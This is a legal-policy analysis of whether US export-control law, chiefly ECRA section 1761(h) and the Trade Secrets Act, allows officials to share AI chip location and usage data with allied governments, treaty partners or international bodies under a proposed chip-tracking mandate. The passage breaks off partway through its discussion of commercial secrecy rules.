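# Sharing export-control chip data with foreign governments: US legal barriers and how a first statute could authorize it

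## What chip data would exist, who would hold it and who might ask for it

The United States restricts exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and since 2022 those restrictions have covered its most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants or refuses export licenses and looks for violations. Congress is now close to requiring checks on where such chips are after they leave the country. These checks would create records of where the chips are, who uses them and perhaps how. Foreign governments may ask for those records, and the official who gets the request will need to know whether US law allows sharing them.

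A license shows where an exporter meant to send a chip, but not where the chip is a year later. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives two reasons why this gap is wide, both from an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a study of the problem at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them, so US law enforcement seldom has a chance to stop a shipment. And a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that runs it. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, meaning that the chip ends up somewhere BIS did not approve.

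Nobody knows how much diversion there is. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which provide a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory tracking, cites a February Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that US rules bar from sale to China.

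BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' admissions of their own violations and visits to customers overseas. Location checks, which are any methods of confirming where an exported chip is, would add more direct leads. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged that only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, the ping, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to rely on.

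In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. The result is good evidence that a chip is not in China, but it can't reliably show which building the chip is in. CSET's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though the team would keep inspections for following up on leads.

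### The June 2026 Chip Security text

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the fullest recent draft of a mandate. Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed it on June 28 to add a chip security section to the annual defense policy bill. If Congress enacts something like it, that law will be the first US statute to require location checks or similar security measures on exported AI chips ("the first mandate statute").

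The draft covers certain chips, and computers and other products containing them, that companies design or market for data centers. It excludes central processors, most network switches and chips inside the United States. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require every covered chip or product sent to a foreign country, or moved within one, to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets someone reliably verify whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern. These are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary adds.

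The definition of a mechanism is broad, and the choice of mechanism decides what data will exist:

- **On-site audits or inventories.** Someone goes to the approved address and counts. This produces an address, an operator and a number of chips, and possibly a list of serial numbers.
- **Attestations.** A company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable confirms periodically that all the chips are accounted for. The company must keep continuous and secure control over operation, repair and disposal. The government may receive little more than a signed statement, while the inventory behind it stays with the company.
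- **Pings.** Software or firmware on the chip answers a trusted server, which produces a dated result for each chip.
- **Anything else** that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The Secretary could also set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. One data center might therefore produce a log of daily pings while another in the same city produces a yearly letter.

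None of this creates a government database by itself. A separate paragraph on enforcement gives Commerce three discretionary powers. Commerce may verify the ownership and location of an exported chip. It may keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and current end-user. It may also demand the information needed for that record from anyone who helps to design, make, sell, distribute or export a chip, who transfers one under a license, or who has a role in its physical security or oversight.

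That list of people includes Nvidia, as a designer and seller, and also distributors and resellers. It does not plainly include a foreign cloud company that only runs the chips, although a lawyer could argue that running a data center involves "oversight" or "physical security". Commerce may well find it easier to get the data from the American seller. The submitter, the company that gives data to the US government, would then be a different company from the one whose business the data describes.

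The record would include a chip's location and end-user, but not how hard the chip ran or what kind of work it did, and Commerce could demand only the information it needs to maintain the record. Data on use could come later. Two years after enactment, Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation" of covered chips, and it would then have up to two more years to require them. Some of those methods would probably involve monitoring what a chip does.

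The reporting rule is also optional. Commerce's final regulation "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after the company has had reasonable time to verify or repair it. Evidence of tampering would count as a failure. A data center whose chips all pass their checks would send BIS nothing under this rule.

Huizenga's draft has no clause on foreign governments or international bodies. It extends ECRA's confidentiality provision, section 1761(h), to the new program and requires Commerce to work out how the rules can operate in countries with data-localization or privacy laws. Drafters would have to write a new clause authorizing officials to give the data to foreign recipients (a "sharing clause").

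### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stand-alone version, H.R. 3447, on March 26, 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's June amendment apparently never reached a vote. The House Rules Committee allowed only the amendments on its list, and the entry under Huizenga's name in *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's running record of floor amendments, concerns missile technology for Australia and the United Kingdom. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's status report *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

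The Senate has been the more promising route, despite a bad start. On July 14, a motion to cut off debate on taking up the Senate's own bill failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against. The next day, Senator Jim Banks's office posted a news item, *Tech* (2026), in which unnamed sources said that the managers' package of changes to that bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the best chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

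On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip bills, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense package, and that Bloomberg expected the package to come out within days. On the morning of Scott's announcement, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) had put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65 percent, which now looks low.

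The mandate is likely but not yet law, and as of December 4 the negotiators had not released their final wording. The June draft remains the best guide to it but needs some care, because the wording has changed before, mostly in ways that give Commerce more discretion. An August 2025 version posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required the Secretary to impose a notification duty on license holders. By June 2026, the failure report was something the Secretary "may include". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee text, which called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June draft instead called for verification consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress.

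Faisal says the December package makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June draft. His description is too brief to settle the details that matter for foreign sharing. When the final text appears, readers can check whether the record of chips and the failure report are still optional, whether section 1761(h) still applies, and whether the negotiators added anything about foreign governments.

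Under the June draft, Commerce would report to Congress 210 days after enactment, propose regulations at 270 days and finish them within a year. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. Commerce could also waive any part of the requirement on 30 days' notice to Congress if it found, among other things, that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness.

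### What companies hold already

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, gives it away free and uses it to monitor more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia now presents it as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance. The company also said it would keep sending people to customer sites to confirm that chips are where they should be.

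In May Nvidia pitched Fleet Intelligence to customers as a managed service, and export compliance was not yet a selling point. The service displays all of a company's chips around the world, monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. The display needs an inventory by site, and the integrity check needs something that identifies each chip. Health monitoring usually relies on readings such as temperature, power draw and load, and a chip's load over time reveals a good deal about how its owner uses it. A tool that companies adopt to satisfy export rules may therefore collect more data than export enforcement needs.

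Nvidia itself imposes the requirement on its customers, and data collected under it does not go automatically to BIS. Faisal says the software can track processors for US government audits, which suggests officials would see the data when they ask. Customers have a reason to cooperate. In November BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at one Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped its customers get approved.

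The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, made a similar assumption about who would have the data. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) treats the duty to provide information as arising when Commerce requests it, and CBO expected companies to have the information readily available. It also expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Their listed tasks are writing regulations, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and do not include running a live register of every covered chip abroad.

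BIS already has license applications, which show who was supposed to receive how many chips, and the new licensing rules for those five countries will bring in more. It also has whatever its inspectors and informants have found. From these it could estimate the number of chips in a country, with an error that grows with the amount of smuggling. It probably could not say where a particular chip was on a given date. To get that record, it would first have to use its power to demand information, so a sharing clause will accomplish little if Commerce never collects the data it covers.

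### Four kinds of data and three kinds of recipient

A foreign request for "chip data" could refer to very different kinds of information, and the law treats them differently. Most of what anyone would ask for falls into four categories.

**Country totals** give the number of covered chips in a country without naming any company or site. **Site records** give the address, operator and chip count of each facility. **Chip logs** contain entries for individual chips, and each entry gives the chip's identifier, a time and the result of a location check. **Usage records** show how hard chips were run, for how long or for what kind of work.

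The categories become more revealing in roughly that order, but a country total can expose a company that owns nearly all the chips in the country. A chip log based on pings may contain no address, and in that respect reveals less than a site record.

The recipients differ too, mainly in what they would do with the data and what they might do to the United States with it.

An ally that enforces export controls might request chip data to catch smugglers. For example, its customs officers might find a warehouse full of servers and want to know whether the serial numbers match chips that a reseller reported as installed elsewhere. This request for chip logs or site records would be narrow and probably tied to one investigation, and the ally would share the United States' interest in the answer.

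A treaty partner is a state, whether ally or rival, that has agreed to exchange chip data with the United States. If the agreement limits how much computing power each side may build up, or commits both sides to declare it, the partner will want enough data to check whether US declarations are true. A rival will also learn from that data where American companies and their customers are strong, and perhaps where to direct spies or saboteurs.

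An international body, such as an inspectorate set up by treaty, would compare declarations from many governments. It would have no chip industry of its own to favor. But it would have many member states and a multinational staff, so a file that US officials give it may reach governments they would never have shared it with directly.

### The running example

An invented country that hosts 10,000 covered chips can illustrate how each law affects each kind of data. Three operators hold the chips, each at a single facility. Operator A, the local subsidiary of an American cloud company, has 9,000 chips, and the parent company attests to their location. Operator B, a neocloud with no American owner, has 700 and runs location software on them. Operator C, a small local company, has 300, which an auditor counts on site once a year.

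A rival that has a treaty with the United States on AI computing power might write to Washington for all four kinds of data about the country.

| Kind of data | What a full answer would contain | Who has it before BIS makes a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Country totals | One number: 10,000 | Perhaps no one; BIS could estimate it from licenses |
| Site records | Three lines, with addresses and counts of 9,000, 700 and 300 | The operators and some of their suppliers |
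| Chip logs | Up to 10,000 entries for each round of checks | A's parent, B and its software vendor, C's auditor |
| Usage records | Load and running time, by chip or by facility | The operators, and possibly the software vendor |

The split is deliberately uneven to show how the total, which looks like the most harmless item in the partner's letter, comes close to revealing one company's capacity. Someone who learns only the total and guesses that Operator A has all 10,000 chips will be off by 1,000, or about 11 percent of A's true count. Operator B can make a closer guess, because it can subtract its own 700 chips and work out that A and C have 9,300 between them.

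The volume of data rises quickly down the table. If every chip answered one ping a day, the logs would grow by 3.65 million entries a year. But in this country the logs would be incomplete. Operator B's 700 chips would have dated results, and Operator C's 300 would appear once a year. Operator A's 9,000 might not appear at all, depending on what records its parent keeps to support its attestations, so the largest operator may have given the US government the least detail.

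A rival would probably value usage records most. Three hundred chips running near full load for six weeks looks like a company training a new model, while a load that rises each morning and falls each night looks like a service for customers. Neither pattern is proof, but combined with site records, usage records would show a competitor or an intelligence agency which company is building something and roughly when it will finish.

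When the letter arrives, Washington could truthfully reply that it has only an estimate of the total. So that the legal checks have data to apply to, we assume instead that BIS has already used its demand power to get the totals, site records and chip logs for all three operators. We also assume that the companies gave it usage records voluntarily, because the June draft does not clearly let Commerce demand them.

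## Check whether the Export Control Reform Act allows the disclosure

ECRA probably leaves BIS free to share chip data with a foreign government in confidence. But no court has decided the point, and in 1985 two appeals courts read similar words in an antitrust law as barring confidential sharing. An official who wants a safe answer should ask the Commerce Secretary for a written determination that sharing the data is in the national interest. That determination would satisfy section 1761(h) on almost any reading.

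### What the provision covers

Section 1761(h) of ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, allows the government to withhold information it obtains under the Act only as far as a statute permits. But it also requires officials to keep a broad class of information from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

The class covers anything people submit or the government obtains in connection with a license application, a recordkeeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity, or "other operations" under the act. Congress's examples include licenses, the reasoning behind licensing decisions, evidence from investigations, and information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation."

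Chip data easily falls within the Act's confidentiality provision. If BIS requires an operator to submit its address and chip count for BIS's record, that is a reporting requirement. So is a requirement to report that a chip failed its location check, and such a report may also start an investigation. The provision applies even if the information is not secret or valuable and the submitter did not ask for confidentiality.

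But section 1761(h) restricts only the government. In the running example, Operator A's American parent could show its own inventory to a foreign ministry without violating the section, although its contracts or other laws might forbid the disclosure.

The ban on public disclosure says that protected information "shall not be subject to disclosure under section 552(b)(3)" of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The drafters almost certainly meant that the information is exempt from FOIA under that paragraph, usually called Exemption 3, which lets an agency withhold records that another statute specifically shields. The wording is awkward because Exemption 3 authorizes withholding, so no one obtains records under it. The drafters had a reason to cite the paragraph by number, because since 2009 a new statute has qualified for Exemption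 3 only if it does so.

The slip has some bearing on foreign sharing because Congress paired "public disclosure" with FOIA, which suggests it was thinking of journalists, competitors and other members of the public. The phrase adds to the FOIA exemption even if it does not cover foreign governments. A FOIA exemption usually lets an agency withhold a record without requiring it to, so the separate ban stops BIS from publishing a company's file on its own initiative.

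### Where the wording came from

Congress has protected export data since 1949, and disputes over the wording have mostly concerned FOIA. Judge Rogers (2003) recounted the history in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1978 the court ruled in *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* that the confidentiality provision of the 1969 export law was too vague to qualify under FOIA's Exemption 3, because it referred to all "information obtained" under the act without naming particular types. Congress responded with section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which singled out information about license applications.

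ECRA repealed section 12(c) along with most of the 1979 act, but its text is still available in an older edition of the U.S. Code's *§ 4614. Enforcement*. Under section 12(c), confidential information that the government had obtained by June 30, 1980 could not be "published or disclosed" unless the Secretary found that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. For license information obtained after that date, Congress required only that officials withhold it from "public disclosure", also with a national-interest exception.

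This contrast helps anyone who wants to share the data, because a ban on public disclosure covers a confidential handover much less clearly than a ban on disclosure, which covers one on its face. Congress put both phrases in the same paragraph, so it could easily have noticed the difference. Still, the history Rogers recounts makes it doubtful that anyone chose the newer phrase with foreign governments in mind. Congress was repairing the damage from *Kreps* and wanted to protect license data better than before.

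In July 1999, the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, asked Commerce for records of license applications for exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia since the start of 1995, including each applicant, end-user, value and stated use. Commerce released country totals but withheld the details. The group sued, arguing that the 1979 act had expired in 1994 and that an expired statute could not justify withholding records under Exemption 3.

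The court sided with Commerce, two to one. Rogers reasoned that Congress had expected the act to lapse from time to time, had authorized the president to keep the export system running under emergency powers, and had always wanted license data kept confidential. Judge Randolph, dissenting, objected that the majority was enforcing the intentions behind a law that no longer existed. Congress later tried to remove the doubt with a 2014 law declaring that section 12(c) had been in effect since August 2001 and qualified under Exemption 3, but only for four more years. ECRA replaced the arrangement in August 2018, four months before it was due to expire.

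ECRA has no expiry date, so Randolph's objection no longer matters in practice. *Wisconsin Project* is still good evidence that courts will protect detailed export data from the public, but the judges did not need to consider whether BIS could give the same data to another government. When Congress wrote section 1761(h), it protected much more information than license applications, but it kept the phrase "public disclosure" and did not broaden the ban in the same way.

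### Whether a confidential handover is "public disclosure"

In ordinary English, an official who passes a sealed file to a foreign ministry has not made it public. Other parts of section 1761(h) fit that meaning. A congressional committee that receives confidential export data may not "disclose" it unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, may not "disclose" it except to Congress. Only the ban on the executive branch includes the word "public," and courts usually presume that such a difference in wording within one subsection is deliberate.

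The treaty example gives some further support. If "furnished" refers to information that the United States gives its treaty partners, Congress expected that some data would go to foreign governments and still need protection from public disclosure. Sharing data with a foreign government would then have to be different from disclosing it to the public.

The word "furnish" is ambiguous, however. Elsewhere in section 1761(h), federal officials "furnish" information to other agencies, while in the 1979 act companies were "furnishing" information to the government. The example might therefore cover only reports that an American company files because a treaty requires them. Under either meaning, the example is part of a list of things officials must protect. A Commerce lawyer can cite it to show that Congress had international exchanges in mind, but it does not authorize one.

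Several courts have read similar language narrowly. Judge Oakes (1985) describes their decisions in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*, although his own court ruled the other way. Until 1980, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make public the information it gathered, "except trade secrets and names of customers". In *Interco* (1979), a federal trial court in Washington held that this exception did not stop the FTC from giving trade secrets to state law enforcement in confidence. The D.C. Circuit had already held in *Ashland Oil* (1976) and *Exxon* (1978) that the exception did not stop the FTC from giving them to Congress.

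A suit against Commerce would probably be heard in the D.C. Circuit, so those two decisions matter. Their help is limited because Congress is part of the US government and can generally demand information from agencies. *Interco* is closer because it involved a separate government with its own purposes, but that government was a state, which is bound by federal law in ways a foreign government mostly is not.

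BIS needs authority to share the data even if no law forbids it. It can easily find that authority when the recipient is an ally pursuing smugglers. Section 1761 allows Commerce to investigate outside the United States, and ECRA's policy section calls for coordination with other countries' export controls. Telling allied customs officers where a seized chip was supposed to be is a normal part of an investigation.

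If a rival government requested an American cloud company's usage records under a treaty on computing power, sending them would not help enforce US export controls and could well undermine them. Commerce would therefore have to rely on the treaty itself, or on the statute that Congress passed to carry it out.

### The recipients that Congress named

Section 1761(h) has detailed rules on who may see export data, and every recipient is American. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain the data on request. GAO has limited access. Federal officials must give enforcement information to other agencies that enforce ECRA, and may share it case by case with agencies that do not.

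One might infer from the list of permitted recipients that Congress meant to exclude everyone else. The case-by-case rule is the strongest support for this reading. Congress evidently thought it worth saying that BIS may share a file with another federal department, and it would be odd if BIS needed permission for that but not for sending the file to the Chinese government. Congress also barred each listed recipient outside the executive branch from disclosing the data further. It wrote no such rule for foreign governments, which suggests that it did not expect them to receive the data. The 2018 law that contained ECRA also contained a foreign-investment review law that expressly lets officials share information with allied governments.

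In *Lieberman* the Second Circuit accepted an argument of this kind. Companies planning large mergers must send the FTC and the Justice Department confidential information in advance. Congress exempted that information from FOIA and provided that none of it "may be made public" except in administrative or judicial proceedings. It added that this did not prevent disclosure to Congress. Four state attorneys general wanted material on the merger of Texaco and Getty Oil. They promised to keep it confidential and argued that they were not "the public".

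Oakes thought the text did not settle the matter, but he found the exception for Congress significant. If "public" excluded state officials, it presumably excluded members of Congress too, and Congress would not have needed to exempt itself. He relied more on the law's purpose. Congress had designed a fast system for federal agencies to review mergers, and he doubted it wanted fifty state attorneys general second-guessing those agencies.

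The Fifth Circuit had reached the same result earlier that year. Texas wanted the merger files of Chevron and Gulf, and had promised in writing to keep them confidential except for law enforcement. Judge Higginbotham (1985), in *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission*, treated the two listed kinds of disclosure as evidence that Congress had banned all others. He also noted that Texas might use the files to challenge a merger the FTC had tentatively approved. So a recipient that promises secrecy may still count as part of "the public".

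The merger provision closely resembles section 1761(h). Both have a FOIA exemption, a ban on making the information public and a special rule for Congress. These cases are therefore the best authority against sharing without a determination, but for several reasons they are weaker authority for export data than for merger files.

The merger law gave state officials no role, whereas section 1761(h) mentions information exchanged under treaties. The FTC could also point to a floor statement by Representative Peter Rodino, a sponsor, that agencies could not choose to release merger data "to anyone". Higginbotham gave the statement weight, while Oakes agreed that it helped the FTC but did not rely on it. Neither these cases nor *Wisconsin Project* cites anything comparable from the record of section 1761(h). Higginbotham also deferred to the agencies' interpretation, under a doctrine the Supreme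 Court abandoned in 2024. Oakes did not, so that change does not affect his reasoning.

An argument from purpose would also lead to different results depending on which government asked. An ally's customs service that wants to catch smugglers is helping to enforce US controls, while a rival might use the data to get around them. But a court could hardly decide that "public" includes the rival and excludes the ally. The national-interest determination is the sensible place to weigh that difference.

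### What a national-interest determination would do

Even if a court followed *Lieberman* and held that a foreign government is part of the public, BIS could still share the data. Section 1761(h) allows any release that the Secretary determines to be in the national interest, and it does not limit who may receive the information.

That exception is also the main reason to reject an absolute ban on foreign recipients. Under such a ban, the Secretary could post the whole chip record on a public website but could not send one page of it confidentially to Canada, and it is hard to see why Congress would want that.

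The realistic disagreement is therefore over whether the Secretary must make a determination first. The determination is an exception to the ban, so it is needed only if the ban applies. The ordinary meaning of "public disclosure" suggests that the ban does not apply, but the merger cases suggest that it may. Obtaining a determination resolves the disagreement easily, at least for a single request.

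Congress did not specify what the Secretary must consider, and it did not require notice to the company, a hearing or publication. A court is also unlikely to examine the decision closely, because the next provision of ECRA, section 1762, exempts most decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter that companies normally use to sue an agency. A company might still argue that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the statute, but those cases are hard to win. In practice, Commerce's lawyers may therefore decide what "public disclosure" means. The exemption does not cover FOIA, which helps explain why the case law comes from people asking for export records and not from companies trying to stop Commerce from sharing them.

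Because of this freedom, the determination needs careful wording. If the Secretary finds only that "release" of a file is in the national interest, a journalist could argue that the finding also removes the FOIA protection, because the same exception applies to both the bar on disclosure and the FOIA protection. The determination should name the foreign recipient, the data and the purpose, and should state that releasing the data to anyone else is not in the national interest. It should also set conditions on what the recipient may do with the file, since section 1761(h) sets none.

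In a routine exchange, daily pings would produce millions of log entries a year, too many for the Secretary to consider one by one. Congress did not say whether one determination can cover a whole category of data, including data that BIS has yet to collect. The text does not rule it out, and the lack of judicial review makes a successful challenge unlikely. But the less the Secretary knows about the data and the recipient, the less a determination looks like a judgment about "such information", the phrase used in the statute. A treaty that required monthly exchanges for ten years would be more legally secure if Congress separately authorized them.

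Even with a determination under section 1761(h), the handover could violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without legal authority.

### What BIS does now

BIS has not updated its confidentiality rules to reflect ECRA. The main rule is section 748.1(c) of its regulations, where BIS promises not to make license information "available to the public" without approval from the Secretary or the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. BIS makes a similar promise about license applications and "related information" in an order in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 736*, but that order mentions only the Secretary's approval. Both still cite section 12(c) of the 1979 act. BIS last amended the section in 2016 and the supplement in 2014, before Congress passed ECRA.

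Neither rule mentions foreign governments or any legal limit on sharing with allies. Their wording fits the view that a confidential handover is not public disclosure, but BIS was probably just repeating the statute. The difference over who may approve a release creates a small risk, so an Under Secretary who signs a determination should be able to point to a written delegation from the Secretary. For a sensitive foreign request, it would be simpler to have the Secretary sign.

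BIS regularly exchanges information with other governments. The United States belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members tell each other about certain sales to countries outside the group. So that the United States can meet that commitment, Part 743 of BIS's regulations requires exporters to report twice a year on certain sensitive goods they ship without an individual license. The reports on dual-use goods give the type of item, the number of units and the destination country, so they resemble country totals more than site records. Wassenaar members also notify each other when they refuse to license sensitive goods, and the arrangement's founding documents list the intended end-user among the suggested contents of such a notice.

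Enforcement requires sharing even more detail. BIS posts officers abroad to visit foreign buyers. In China, the commerce ministry arranges those visits under a 2004 understanding, so BIS has to tell a rival government which company it wants to visit. In 2023, BIS and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set up the Export Enforcement Five to coordinate enforcement and exchange information.

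If these exchanges were public disclosures, the Secretary would have to make a determination for each one, or at least a standing determination for each program. That makes the strict reading inconvenient, and a court would probably hesitate to upset decades of cooperation. But practice is weak evidence of what the law permits, because some exchanges may rest on unpublished Commerce determinations and others on the company's consent. None involves a continuing supply of location data on thousands of privately owned machines.

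BIS also runs a program on foreign threats to US supply chains for information and communications technology. Under its confidentiality rule, as reproduced on the trade-regulation website CustomsMobile, Commerce may disclose protected information at the request of a foreign government that is a US "ally or partner", to the extent national security requires. The rule does not govern export data, but drafters could use it as a model. Opponents of sharing could also cite it as evidence that Commerce mentions foreign governments when it wants to allow disclosure to them, though a regulation for one program is poor evidence of what Congress meant in another. A statute based on this rule would not cover a rival that had a treaty with the United States, unless the treaty made the rival a "partner".

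### What the June 2026 draft would carry over

Huizenga's draft applies sections 1761(h) and 1762 to its chip security program "in the same manner and to the same extent" as to ECRA. This would benefit the companies that supply the data, because their site records and chip logs would be protected from FOIA requests as soon as BIS received them. Congressional committees could still demand the data, and BIS could pass it to other federal agencies.

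The clause would extend the existing protection to this data, along with the uncertainty about sharing it with foreign governments. The draft does not specify whether a foreign government is part of the public, and it adds no foreign recipient to the list. It does direct Commerce to ask for public comment on how "information should be securely shared between entities". In context, this concerns companies that have to exchange data to comply with the rules and send notices to BIS, so the phrase offers very little legal support for a power to share with foreign governments.

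Enactment might even make the case for sharing slightly harder. A court could observe that Congress created a program about chips in foreign countries, considered who should see the data, and kept the existing rules. Any inference against sharing would be weak, because Congress often borrows a standard provision without thinking through every use. It would be stronger if the negotiators had discussed foreign sharing and dropped it.

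The merger cases also show that what a sponsor says before the vote could influence how judges read the statute. Higginbotham, at least, gave weight to Rodino's floor statement. Rodino recalled in a letter years later that Congress had not considered whether state officials could have the data, but Oakes gave the letter little or no weight. A sponsor of the chip bill who believes that section 1761(h) allows confidential sharing with allies should say so on the floor, or have the negotiators put it in the explanatory statement that accompanies the defense bill. An explicit clause would be far better, since judges may ignore such statements.

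The exemption from judicial review that the draft carries over would also apply. Companies that objected to sharing could comment while Commerce wrote the regulations, because the draft separately requires public consultation. After that, they would have little recourse against a particular disclosure.

### How the four kinds of data come out

The rival in the running example has asked for all the information BIS holds on the country's 10,000 chips. Section 1761(h) affects the four parts of that request as follows.

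| Kind of data | Does section 1761(h) protect it? | Should BIS get a determination first? |
|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Doubtful, unless the total reveals one company's data | Yes here, because Operator A dominates the total |
| Site records | Yes | Yes |
| Chip logs | Yes | Yes, and it would have to cover future entries if the exchange continues |
| Usage records | Very probably, even if the companies volunteered them | Yes, and the finding would be hard to justify |

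Country totals have the least certain legal status. Each company submits its own count and BIS adds them up, so one can argue that nobody "submitted" the total and BIS did not "obtain" it. Commerce acted consistently with this view when it gave the Wisconsin Project country figures, although the court never had to rule on those figures because the group already had them. *Lieberman* supports the opposite view. The states in that case asked only for memoranda that FTC staff had written from the companies' filings, and Oakes treated the memoranda no differently from the filings.

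The two can be reconciled by asking what the recipient could work out about individual operators. A total for a country with forty operators of similar size reveals almost nothing about any one of them. In the example, the total is close to Operator A's own figure, and BIS should treat it as such.

Site records are clearly protected. In *Lessner v. Department of Commerce* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that Commerce could refuse to release even the names of companies licensed to export to the Soviet Union. An address and a chip count reveal more than a name. Deleting the operators' names would not help much, because anyone who follows the industry would recognize the facility with 9,000 chips.

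Section 1761(h) gives chip logs the same protection whether they come from Operator B's location software or Operator C's yearly audit. It has no exception for entries that seem trivial.

The statute appears to cover the usage records, though there is some doubt because the companies in the example gave them to BIS voluntarily. It covers information that people submit as well as information the government obtains, and its phrase "other operations" is broad enough to include a voluntary program that helps BIS detect diversion. If a company sent its records for an unrelated reason, the link to ECRA would be harder to show, and BIS should record why it accepted them.

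The Secretary could still lawfully determine that giving usage records to a rival is in the national interest, perhaps because the treaty depends on sharing them and the rival must supply its own in return. The finding would have to explain why the benefit outweighs revealing to a competitor when Operator A is training a new model. If an ally asked to match a few serial numbers from a raided warehouse, the Secretary could justify the disclosure in a paragraph.

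## Check the commercial secrecy rules

Chip data is a company's business information as well as an export record, so a second set of laws protects it. The main one is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that binds federal officials. A statute that clearly permits foreign sharing would satisfy the Act, and a national-interest determination under section 1761(h) probably would too. If Congress promises companies secrecy and later breaks the promise, the Constitution may require the government to pay them for what they lose.

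### What a competitor could learn

Site records show how many chips a cloud company has at each address, from which a rival can estimate how much computing time the company can sell there and when it will run short. The counts can also expose prices. If Operator B's accounts show that it spent $24.5 million on chips, and a site record shows 700 of them, it paid an average of $35,000 each, and the next buyer will ask for the same price. BIS's record would also include each chip's current end-user, which comes close to a list of the resellers' customers.

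A year of entries in a chip log can show when new machines arrived and how fast the operator replaces old ones, even though a single entry reveals little.

Usage records are the most revealing. They could contain the kind of data that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors. According to Converge Digest, this includes how busy chips are and their memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of memory). Generating text for users tends to strain a chip's memory more than training does, so the two readings together help an outsider guess what the chip is doing.

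### Who and what the Trade Secrets Act covers

The Act is section 1905 of the federal criminal code. The current text, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, applies to officers and employees of the United States and a few others who work on the government's behalf. It does not apply to Nvidia or to a foreign cloud company. It also does not apply to foreign officials, so it would not punish a ministry that received a file from BIS and passed it to a local chipmaker.

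The Act covers anything officials learn in their work that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus. It also covers confidential statistical data and the amount or source of a company's income, profits, losses or spending. Information can therefore be covered without being a trade secret in the ordinary sense. For example, the number of chips at a data center and records of how heavily they were used both relate to the operator's operations.

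Officials may not disclose this information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". This ban covers confidential disclosure to a foreign ministry as well as publication. The argument that a confidential handover is not "public disclosure" may satisfy section 1761(h), but BIS still needs a law that authorizes the handover.

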